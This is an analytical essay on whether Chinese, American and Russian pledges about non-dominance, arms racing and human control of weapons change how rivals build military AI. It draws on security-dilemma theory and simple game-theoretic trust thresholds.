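# Whether promises not to seek dominance change how great powers build or restrain military AI

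## What an assurance of non-dominance is and why a rival might want one

An assurance of non-dominance is a state's statement that it will not use its power to dominate others. Governments now give such assurances while they build military AI.

China gave an assurance of non-dominance in a 2025 white paper from its State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. Beijing promises in it that it "will never seek hegemony or expansion" and says that a stronger Chinese military is good for peace, according to Asia News Network's *China releases white paper on arms control in new era*. Meanwhile, China's armed forces are adopting AI. The United States openly seeks dominance in AI. President Donald Trump has said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence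 Around AI and Stability?* Yet Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After the Chinese leader Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026, China's account of the talks extended the principle of human control to AI in general.

So one power disclaims dominance but still arms, while the other wants to win but accepts a limit. Both may be sincere. A government that wants only safety may still want the best weapons it can get, and one bent on winning may still not want a machine to start a nuclear war. A rival has to work out whether such statements give it any reason to build less, or to build something else.

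### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each must worry that another will attack or subjugate it, so each gathers power. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst too. This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Herz thought this cycle was as old as human society and that the atomic stand-off of his own day was its extreme case.

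The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar view by studying past wars. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture published the same year, he observed that people in the middle of a fight see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that each side was half right and that a predicament had brought them into conflict.

Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, note that Herz stressed how fear sets groups against each other, whereas Butterfield stressed that leaders who know they mean no harm fail to imagine how anyone could find them threatening. Butterfield's version of the problem is harder to address with assurances, because a leader who does not understand why the neighbours are afraid will tend to profess good intentions without changing the things that frighten them.

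Booth and Wheeler also break the security dilemma into two decisions. Leaders must first interpret what a rival is doing, and then choose a response. If they answer a harmless build-up with threats, they create hostility that neither side wanted, but if they trust a hostile state, they expose themselves to coercion. The British government faced this choice over German rearmament in the mid-1930s. Once leaders conclude that the rival is a threat, Booth and Wheeler call the situation a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma. A state offers an assurance to influence how its rival interprets its actions before the rival reaches that conclusion.

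*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), explains when the dilemma is severe and when it isn't. It borrows a story from Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts. Every hunter likes stag best, but any of them may chase a passing rabbit if he doubts the others will stay, and voicing that doubt makes the others more likely to leave too. The simplest reason a rival might want an assurance is that a state that prefers mutual restraint needs some reason to expect it.

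Officials do reason this way. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author thought that Britain would gain if it alone built a line and suffer if Russia alone did, and that if both built, they would only waste money. He therefore favoured building, but he never listed the possibility that neither side would build.

A country with good intentions can still threaten others. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. Jervis argues that the problem was the consequences of British policy, not British desires.

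### Attack, defence and the problem with software

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. He gave more weight to the second factor because a visible difference between the forces comes close to abolishing the dilemma, while a defensive advantage only softens it. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another, and an aggressor's weapons purchases give others warning. He combined the two factors to describe four possible worlds.

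| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do, and a crisis tempts both sides to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma persists in a milder form, and peaceful states may find policies that suit them both. Most of history looks like this. |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of an attack. | Doubly stable: peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons for attack, and aggressors reveal themselves. |

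Where AI belongs in the table depends partly on whether it favors attackers or defenders, which is still disputed. The dispute extends to cyber operations, which AI may affect earlier than most fields. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) collects nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's, and concludes that the field is too varied for a single answer. *Deception and Detection*, an article in *International Security*, argues that AI favors defenders because attackers depend on creative deception and so gain less from automation.

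Software is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Jervis's clearest example of a defensive weapon was a fort, which cannot move into another country's territory. Foreign observers can often estimate the calibre of a gun or the range of a missile, but code has no comparable features. A program that recognises vehicles in video can warn a garrison of an approaching column or pick out targets for an invasion. A program that finds flaws in a network can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them.

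Outsiders may not know whether an AI system is military at all, let alone whether it is meant for attack or defence. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Alan Hickey of OpenAI (2024) argues that foundation models, the large models that developers train on vast quantities of data and then adapt to many tasks, are easy to switch from civilian to military work. A model for medical diagnosis could help with triage on a battlefield, and one for customer support could analyse intelligence. States want these models throughout their economies for commercial reasons, but adopting them also strengthens their armed forces, so a rival has to guess at the purpose.

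Training a large model takes a cluster of thousands of advanced chips, along with power and cooling, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) counts such clusters among the more promising things to monitor. But the same cluster may run research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so an observer could learn roughly how much computing power a rival has without knowing what the rival uses it for.

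*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes hardware that would let other states verify that a military AI system is set up only for defence. For instance, a state might train the language model controlling a drone to refuse any part in offensive action, and foreign inspectors could confirm the training. If this worked, other states could tell defensive software from offensive software, a difference that is otherwise hidden. But a drone that only defends can still free other forces to advance. This is an old objection to defensive weapons. Booth and Wheeler note that a shield becomes part of an attack when its owner also carries a sword, which is how Russian and Chinese planners have read American missile defences.

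Even if offensive and defensive arms could be clearly distinguished, a rival might learn less from a state's choice between them than Jervis hoped. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that where defence has the advantage, every state buys defensive arms whatever its motives, so buying them reveals little and only a large concession shows a benign motive. In Montgomery's account, states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only if attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Military AI does not meet the first condition, at least for now.

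### The assurance inside a threat

The economist Thomas Schelling used the word "assurance" in a narrower sense. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he argued that a threat works only if the other side believes it can escape the harm by complying. A victim who is certain to die has no choice to make. In his best-known illustration, from the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, "One more step and I shoot" deters only together with the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't."

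Without a promise not to attack an enemy who complies, the threat backfires. An enemy who expects to be attacked whatever he does has more reason to strike, and to strike soon. Schelling added that the promise behind a deterrent threat becomes more credible over time, because each day that the enemy stays back and nobody shoots confirms it. It is harder to make a credible promise when demanding that the enemy give something up, because a man ordered to retreat a mile has to trust that he won't then be ordered to retreat another.

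Schelling's assurance is always conditional and concerns conduct. In military AI, a state might say that it will field weapons that attack without a human decision if its rival does, and will hold back if its rival holds back. Reassurance about general aims, such as a promise never to seek hegemony, is unconditional and does not tell the rival what it would gain from restraint. An ambitious government may fully keep a conditional bargain because the bargain suits it, and a peaceful one may repeat its good intentions for years without saying what it would do in return for a concession.

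### What military AI covers

A promise about "military AI" can mean very different things. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* states that there is no one military AI, so its effect on deterrence depends on which technology is meant.

Much military AI does routine work. In logistics, a program predicts when an aircraft engine will need repair. In intelligence, a program searches hours of drone video for tanks. Targeting software goes further and proposes targets, from which an officer chooses. Planning tools help a headquarters compare courses of action; Hickey mentions trials of two commercial systems, Donovan and AIP, for battlefield assessment and planning. In cyber operations, a model may look for a way into an enemy's network. Few governments would worry about another country's engine repairs, although an air force with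 fewer broken aircraft is stronger.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated, attract far more argument. The person who activates one may therefore not know which target it will hit, or when, or where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews explained in a November 2026 piece on the United Nations talks about such weapons. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not how it looks. A drone whose remote pilot picks the target and fires does not qualify, however much AI helps fly it. An autonomous weapon also does not need AI. A munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar whose signal matches a stored pattern fits the definition, using much simpler electronics.

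### Pledges about aims, capability and use

Assurances also differ in what they commit a state to. A state can make a pledge about its aims, as China does when it promises never to seek hegemony. It can also make a pledge about capability, meaning what it will build or how much. It might promise to stay out of an arms race or accept a numerical limit, like the ratio of heavy cruisers that Japan and the United States quarrelled over at the London naval conference of 1930. Finally, it can make a pledge about how it will use its weapons, as the United States and China did in 2024 when they agreed on human control over nuclear use.

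A rival has different reasons to care about each kind of pledge. If it believes a pledge about aims, it will think an attack less likely and see less need to arm. But the pledge removes no weapons, and Jervis stressed that leaders cannot bind their successors, or even themselves, to current policy.

A pledge to cap military capability limits the harm a rival could suffer, whatever the speaker's intentions turn out to be. Japan wanted such a limit in 1930, when it asked for 70 percent of American strength. The United States insisted on 60 percent, and Japan's spokesman said that this margin would make an American attack possible and so lead the Japanese public to suspect one. However, a cap requires the speaker to give something up, and outsiders will struggle to verify a cap on software.

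A pledge about how military AI will be used removes a particular danger, such as a nuclear launch that no human ordered, but has little effect on the wider competition. A government could trust its rival's pledge entirely and still want better intelligence software and more drones than the rival has. That may be why two competitors can exchange such pledges more easily than assurances of non-dominance.

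Whether an assurance changes what a rival builds depends on what exactly the state promises, what the rival would do differently if it believed the promise, and whether the rival has good reason to believe it. It also depends on what became of earlier pledges of restraint and on what the states have done since making their promises, both in their weapons programmes and in the agreements they have signed or refused.

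## What China, the United States and Russia promise, and what they leave open

China, the United States and Russia have each made public statements that bear on restraint in military AI, but with most of them it is hard to say what a government would have to do to break its word. They are closer to a promise to cherish peace, which no number of bombers would break, than to a promise to keep no more than 500 bombers.

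### China on hegemony and arms races

China has promised more than the other two. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office promises that the country will never seek hegemony or expansion and will not build spheres of influence. These pledges concern China's aims, and annexing a country that it recognises as independent would break them. Beijing would not see an attack on Taiwan as a breach, because it regards the island as its own territory and vows in the same passage to safeguard China's sovereignty. Taiwan is also where American planners most expect a war with China to start, so Washington could believe the pledges and still prepare for a war over Taiwan.

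The white paper also addresses capability, pledging that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race with other countries". The same sentence says China will instead advance "military intelligence", which in the official English text means building AI into the armed forces, not spying. It will do this in line with worldwide trends in warfare, its security requirements, the practical needs of defence and the state of its own military.

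None of these four considerations sets a limit on China's programme, and the reference to worldwide trends ties the programme to what other armed forces are doing. Most scholars would call it an arms race when states build because others are building, but Beijing probably means something narrower. In the white paper's nuclear chapter, it promises not to race with anyone in spending, numbers or scale. In that sense, a country races only when it tries to match or exceed a rival's totals. Foreign analysts can at least compare the nuclear promise with their estimates of China's warheads, but the AI promise includes no measures like spending, numbers or scale.

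A public order to the Chinese military to overtake the Americans in AI by a certain date would probably break China's pledge, but a larger budget or thousands more autonomous drones would not, because Beijing could describe either as keeping up with the times. China could fairly reply that AI has no equivalent of a warhead count, and that few governments would set themselves a limit while their main rival says openly that it is racing.

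China objected to AI superiority before the white paper. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asked all countries, especially major ones, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also said that nobody should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, or use an advantage in AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. China presented the paper to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years.

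The position paper's recommendations are addressed to every state and bind China only by implication. The word "absolute" also leaves room for interpretation, since a country could seek a long lead in drones or targeting software and maintain that the lead was only relative. Nothing in the paper conflicts with China's 2017 national AI plan, which aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The paper also accepts that countries will continue to develop advanced weapons for legitimate defence. The appeal is best classed as a pledge about aims, because a breach would depend on what a state was seeking rather than what it had built.

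China repeated the appeal with little change in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the United Nations by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The submission asks major countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warns against an arms race.

On 11 March 2026, China's Defence Ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, answered a journalist's question about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reported him as saying that China opposes using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". He also warned that giving algorithms the power of life and death could lead to a world like that of *The Terminator*.

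Jiang was criticising the United States, so his words commit China only in that it would look foolish if it did what it had condemned. They also concern how a country uses a lead. If China gained a lead and used it to coerce a neighbour, anyone could quote Jiang against it. Until then, his statement rules out very little that China could do, and a country that is behind gives up nothing by objecting to the leader's dominance.

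### What China means by human control

On use, China pledges in the white paper that people must bear ultimate responsibility and that all relevant weapons must be under human control. But in a working paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China (2022) described a much looser form of control than having a person approve each attack.

The working paper divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states should ban, and acceptable ones, which each state should regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon has at least these characteristics:

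- It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggests a treaty banning weapons that are lethal, choose their own targets, cannot be called off, strike indiscriminately and learn as they operate. A weapon would need all five traits to be banned. Armies probably would not want such a weapon, because commanders have good reasons to want to be able to call off an attack, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. The ban would not cover a lethal weapon that chose its own targets and learned as it operated, as long as it had a working stop command.

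Acceptable weapons may have "a high degree of autonomy" as long as they comply with the laws of war and humans can suspend them at any time. By this standard, a drone swarm that selects its own targets is under human control if an operator can recall it.

Still, the standard could be demanding if China took "at any time" literally. Armed forces want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator. China makes a similar point in the working paper, describing the main purpose of autonomy as less dependence on humans and outside resources. But nobody can suspend a drone that fights on after losing its link, so China would break its pledge if it fielded lethal drones that keep choosing targets when jammed. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether it had, because the drones' software controls what they do when jammed.

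China has some reasonable arguments for a narrow ban. It says a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defences, and that an autonomous system used only for reconnaissance raises no humanitarian problem. It also wants negotiators to distinguish offensive autonomous weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that target equipment from those that target people. Jervis argued that being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones can ease the security dilemma, but software makes that distinction hard to draw.

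### How Beijing justifies building

Beijing begins its case for military AI by describing its policy as defensive and saying that it will strike only after an attack. Its 2025 white paper then blames "a certain country" for seeking "absolute strategic superiority", provoking confrontation between blocs and withdrawing from arms control agreements. This is clearly the United States, which has military alliances in Asia and has placed intermediate-range missiles there. The State Council does name the United States when it compares defence budgets, using measures such as share of national income and spending per soldier, by which China's spending looks modest.

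Chinese officials also present military AI as something happening to every country. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, called it an irreversible trend at a United Nations meeting in June 2026, according to Fudan University (2026). On this view, a country that adopts military AI is adapting to the world rather than provoking it.

Finally, the white paper mentions staying prepared for "worst-case scenarios and potential threats". These words introduce a list of precautions that includes quality control, plans for responding to risks and training in military ethics, so the worst case may refer to a malfunction as much as to an American attack. But the phrase is ambiguous, and a suspicious reader in Washington is likely to see it as a licence for an unlimited build-up.

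Much of this argument may be sincere. The United States says that it wants to dominate AI, and a cautious Chinese government would take that seriously. But if China's needs depend on what the United States builds, each American programme justifies a Chinese one, and Beijing can describe any quantity of military AI as defensive. Herz described the same spiral in 1950.

In the nuclear chapter, China argues that under present conditions openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice. This suits a country with the smaller arsenal, which may fear that openness about its forces would show an enemy what to hit. Beijing therefore regards a pledge about aims as a serious contribution to security, whereas American officials are more inclined to ask about numbers of weapons.

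### The United States and the goal of dominance

The United States has made no promise not to seek dominance in AI. Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed in January 2025, makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global Artificial Intelligence (AI) dominance" for the purposes of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied this policy to the armed forces. His AI strategy memorandum commits the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, to accelerating "America's Military AI Dominance" and becoming an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and, elsewhere in the memorandum, an "AI arms race". The United States says it intends to win such a race, which China says it will not join.

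In the memorandum, Hegseth orders the Pentagon to move fast and says he wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment, which in AI research means how closely a system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

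Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to include the phrase "any lawful use" in its contracts for AI services within 180 days. Some AI companies' terms of service forbid certain uses of their models, and Hegseth wants models without such restrictions on legal uses. This leaves the law and the government's own policies as the only limits on how the military uses AI. Because the government can change its own policies, the order removes a restraint that the government did not control.

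All this is the opposite of a promise not to seek dominance. A Chinese official who reads Hegseth's memorandum learns that the United States believes it is ahead, intends to stay ahead and considers delay the greater danger. An official already inclined to build military AI would have another reason to do so.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". That is close to the "absolute military advantage" that China asks major powers to renounce.

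Dominance in a technology is different from domination of other countries, and the United States could lead in AI for decades without using its lead to coerce China. Many American strategists believe that a clear lead prevents wars by convincing enemies that they would lose. Washington, like Beijing, also points to a rival. Trump writes in the June memorandum that competitors have been deploying AI and autonomous systems "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is true, American restraint would give the advantage to the less careful side.

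But neither memorandum explains how large a lead would be enough, or what the United States would refrain from doing once it had that lead. As Schelling argued about threats, a rival needs to know what harm it will avoid by holding back, and Washington has not told China that.

### Directive 3000.09 and the limits on American use

American reassurance consists of rules on use, the most important of which is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force.

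The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons lets it build them if they pass a review. Michael Horowitz, whose office led the directive's revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The directive also does not require a human to approve every attack, though many people think it does.

The review requires three senior officials to approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before it enters service. They check that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for instructions. The officials also need a legal review and evidence of realistic testing.

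Many systems do not need this approval. The directive does not cover cyber operations. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects are exempt from the senior review. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive defines as those intended to attack only targets that an operator has chosen. A drone whose software could pick its own targets may therefore avoid the review if the Pentagon does not intend to use it that way. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

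The Pentagon would violate the directive if it fielded an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions without an approval or a waiver. No sentence about AI in China's white paper is as specific. However, a foreign government would have trouble detecting a violation. The Pentagon would not discuss the reviews when DefenseScoop (2023) spent months asking about them. China would have to trust that the officials were doing their job, and trust their idea of what is "appropriate", a word the directive doesn't define.

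The rule is also easy to change, because it is an internal Pentagon instruction and not a commitment to any other country. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. In June, Trump's memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this was the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. The deadline passed in early September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version.

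Congress has tried to make the rule firmer. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises a section of the 2026 defence act on notifying Congress of waivers. A Senate panel later approved a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets, which could one day help an inspector. But Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version of the annual defence bill, the usual way to pass such rules, in July 2026 in protest at the war with Iran, as War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* recounts.

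The US military is preparing for more autonomy. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried the story in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That reply describes current practice, which the doctrine suggests may change. A rival that wants to know what it will face in 2030 would need a promise about the future. The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command operating by October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

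The United States and China have similar ideas of human control. Trump's June memorandum requires military AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. China wants humans to be able to suspend a weapon at any time. Both definitions allow a machine to choose the target as long as someone can intervene. The two governments might therefore agree on a common rule more easily than their rhetoric suggests, but the rule would permit most of the weapons that people hope a promise of human control will prevent.

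### Russia and the fear of someone else's monopoly

Russia's best-known statement on AI comes from a televised lesson that President Vladimir Putin gave to students in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017. He told them that whoever became the leader in AI would rule the world. He added that he would not want anyone to hold such a monopoly, and that if Russia became the leader, it would share the technology with the whole world, as it shares its nuclear technology. Commentators have since quoted the first remark as proof of Russian ambition, often without the rest.

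This assurance of non-dominance is conditional. Russia would break it only if it took the lead in AI and then kept the technology to itself. Russia is far behind the United States and China, so the promise has never been tested. Putin's comparison with nuclear technology also narrows the promise. Russia builds nuclear power stations abroad and supplies fuel for them, but it does not share warhead designs. If it shared AI in the same way, other countries might get civilian software but not military software.

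Putin returned to the subject of monopoly at an AI conference in Moscow in November 2023, when he called the dominance of foreign AI systems in Russia unacceptable and dangerous. Given Russia's position, the dominance he opposed was that of other countries, and by then he was mainly worried about Western models, which he accused of ignoring Russian culture.

Russia made a broader pledge about its aims in the Foreign Policy Concept that Putin approved in March 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It says there that it is not an enemy of the West and has no hostile intentions towards it, but it also lists removing what is left of American domination in world affairs among its priorities. Putin can deny that the invasion contradicts the pledge, because the Kremlin calls the invasion defensive and he has written that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. This exception for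 Ukraine resembles the one Beijing makes for Taiwan, though unlike Beijing, Russia has already acted on it.

Russia has promised very little on military AI. Its 2014 Military Doctrine treats drones and robotic weapons as normal features of modern war and sets no limit on them. In 2022 the Defence Ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI, which Russia then described at the Geneva talks. Russia accepts that the laws of war apply to such weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. This pledge covers how the weapons are used, but it lets each government choose its own form of control.

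When the United Nations asked governments about autonomous weapons in 2024, Russian diplomats said that direct control by an operator was only one way to control such weapons. A state could also restrict the types of target, or the time and area in which a weapon operates. The diplomats rejected the phrase "meaningful human control", which many other governments use, as political and without legal content. They saw no convincing reason for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and opposed a treaty against them.

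Russia's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves out even more. Its 2019 paper for the Geneva talks describes one as an unmanned device, other than ordnance, that carries out missions without an operator being involved at all. A munition that circles until it finds a target is arguably ordnance, in which case it would not count. A drone whose operator plays even a minor part in the mission would not count either.

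Russia defends its position by arguing that an autonomous weapon can make fewer mistakes than a human operator and so spare civilians, and that existing law already forbids the worst uses. Some Western officers would agree with both points. The Russian statements are at least easy for a rival to interpret. Russia has not promised to build less, so a rival would be wrong to plan as though it had.

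### The pledges side by side

| State | Text | Kind of pledge | Exact scope | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | White paper, China's State Council Information Office, 2025 | Aims | No hegemony, expansion or spheres of influence | Taiwan and other territory that China claims; the size of its forces |
| China | The same white paper | Capability | No AI arms race with other countries | What counts as a race; any growth in line with global trends |
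| China | Position paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021; Defence Ministry statement, March 2026 | Aims, mostly as advice to all states or criticism of others | No pursuit of absolute military advantage or dominance through AI; no use of AI to start a war | Any lead short of "absolute" |
| China | Working paper, China, 2022 | Use | Humans can suspend a weapon at any time; a ban on weapons with all five traits | Weapons that choose their own targets but have a stop command |
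| United States | Executive Order 14179, 2025; AI strategy, Department of War, 2026; NSPM-11, White House, 2026 | No pledge of restraint; dominance is the stated goal | American leadership in AI, including military AI | How large a lead is enough, and what the United States would not do with it |
| United States | Directive 3000.09, Department of Defense, 2023 version | Use | Appropriate human judgment over force; senior review of many autonomous weapons | The meaning of "appropriate"; cyber operations; exemptions, waivers and revision |
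| Russia | Putin's remarks in Yaroslavl, 2017 | Aims | Russia will share AI technology if it becomes the leader | Military technology; everything Russia does before it leads |
| Russia | Foreign Policy Concept, 2023 | Aims | No hostile intentions towards the West | Ukraine; all weapons programmes |
| Russia | Statements to the United Nations and the Geneva talks, 2019 to 2024 | Use | Humans remain responsible, and the laws of war apply | The form of human control; all new legal limits, which Russia opposes |

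## What a rival would do differently if it believed the pledge

If officials in Washington believed China's promise never to seek hegemony, they would still have to decide how much military AI to build. Some governments in that position would build less, and others would build as much as before. It therefore helps to work out what a state gains and loses by building before asking whether its rival is sincere.

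### Which game the rivals are playing

Strategists usually describe the choice between building and holding back with one of two games. In both, two states decide separately, and both do better if neither builds than if both do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each state most wants to build while its rival holds back. In the assurance game, also called Rousseau's stag hunt, each most wants both to hold back, and builds only if it fears being left behind. Jervis compared the two and added a third game, Chicken, in which each side would rather give way than have both build.

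| Outcome for a state (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| It builds alone | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both build | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| It holds back alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state will build whether or not it believes its rival will hold back, either to get ahead of a rival that does or to protect itself from one that doesn't. Jervis notes that this is certain only if the states face the choice once. If they expect to face it repeatedly, each may hold back for as long as the other does.

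In the assurance game, a state that becomes confident in its rival's restraint prefers to hold back too. This is the only one of the three games in which a pledge about aims can lead a rival to hold back in a single round. In Chicken, a believable promise of restraint may do harm, because a state that is sure its rival will give way does better by building.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented for illustration. They describe a security-seeking state, one that would restrain itself if it were sure its rival would do the same.

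| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 0 | −10 |
| **State builds** | −1 | −3 |

If only the state builds military AI, it wastes some money and worries its rival. If both build, they pay for an arms race and run a higher risk of war. The state does worst if it holds back while the rival builds, because the rival might then coerce it.

The state does not know what sort of rival it faces. A security-seeking rival will probably restrain itself, and a dominance-seeking one will build for advantage whatever anyone else does. Call the probability that the rival is security-seeking p. Restraint then gives the state −10(1−p) on average, and building gives it −p − 3(1−p). Restraint is at least as good when

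−10(1−p) ≥ −p − 3(1−p)

which simplifies to 8p ≥ 7, or p ≥ 0.875. This is the trust threshold, the lowest probability at which the state should hold back.

Building leaves the state 1 unit worse off if the rival is harmless and 7 units better off if it is not, so the state should refrain only if p, the probability that the rival is harmless, is at least 0.875. A pledge that raised p from 0.85 to 0.9 would therefore change the state's decision, while a pledge that raised it much more, from 0.5 to 0.8, would not.

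The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss from being left behind. If that loss were 5 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.67. Jervis thought that fear of this loss drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and he cited the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead. Supporters replied that "if we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." No Soviet statement about aims could have settled this argument, because it was about the size of the loss. The loss also varies across uses of military AI. Falling behind in software that predicts engine repairs is a nuisance, but falling behind in cyber operations could be much worse, so the same pledge might justify restraint in repair software but not in cyber operations.

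Now suppose the state values dominance and gains 2 from building alone, instead of losing 1. Restraint would be better only if −10(1−p) ≥ 2p − 3(1−p), which requires p to be at least 1.4, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Whatever its rival does, the state does better by building, and it would learn from a sincere promise only that it could build unopposed. A Chinese pledge about aims might, in principle, persuade the United States to stop seeking a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" if it wants that advantage only as protection, but no such pledge will if it wants the advantage for its own sake.

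A state with no wish to dominate anyone can end up in the same position. Suppose building brings it an extra 1.5 whatever the rival does, because it has wars to fight elsewhere, other opponents to deter or an industry to support. Building alone is now worth 0.5, and building alongside the rival is worth -1.5. The threshold rises to 1.0625, which is again impossible to reach. Any bonus above 1 would have this effect, since the state lost only 1 by building needlessly.

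Arms probably often benefit a state even when its main rival poses no threat. Jervis quotes Winston Churchill, who as head of the Royal Navy before the First World War worried that small countries' warships might join a coalition against Britain. Jervis also observes that cooperation is especially hard where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves. The war against Iran in 2026 gave the Pentagon reasons to want better software that had nothing to do with China.

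The bonus also makes a rival's aims a weaker guide to its actions. China could be sincere about not seeking hegemony and still build AI for its own economy or for use against other opponents, whereas the calculation assumed that a rival with no plans to dominate anyone would restrain itself. An American official could therefore believe the pledge and still expect China to build the drones.

### Trust on both sides

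The analysis so far has covered only one state's decision. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) examines what happens when both states must decide. With the payoffs above, its formula gives the same threshold, 0.875, but both states' confidence has to reach it. Suppose Washington were certain that Beijing sought only security, but Beijing saw an 80 percent chance that the same was true of Washington. Beijing would build. Washington would foresee this and build as well, despite its confidence in Beijing's motives. A Chinese assurance can therefore fail because China doubts the United States, and American talk of dominance gives China grounds for doubt.

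Two states that trust each other can still remain stuck in a military AI competition that neither wants, because each does best by building if it expects the other to build.

Restraint is easier when states take turns, as Acemoglu and Wolitzky show. If one state moves first and its rival can see what it did, the first state knows that building will bring a build-up in reply and a loss of 3. Restraint still risks a loss of 10, but only if the rival is dominance-seeking. With the numbers used here, the first state needs a p of only 0.7. The rival needs no prior trust because it can see the first state's restraint.

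That advantage shrinks if the rival sometimes mistakes restraint for building and builds in response. If the chance of such a mistake is one in five, the threshold returns to 0.875, and above that moving first is worse than moving together. Such mistakes are easy to imagine in military AI, because a government that has held back on software has little evidence to show that it did.

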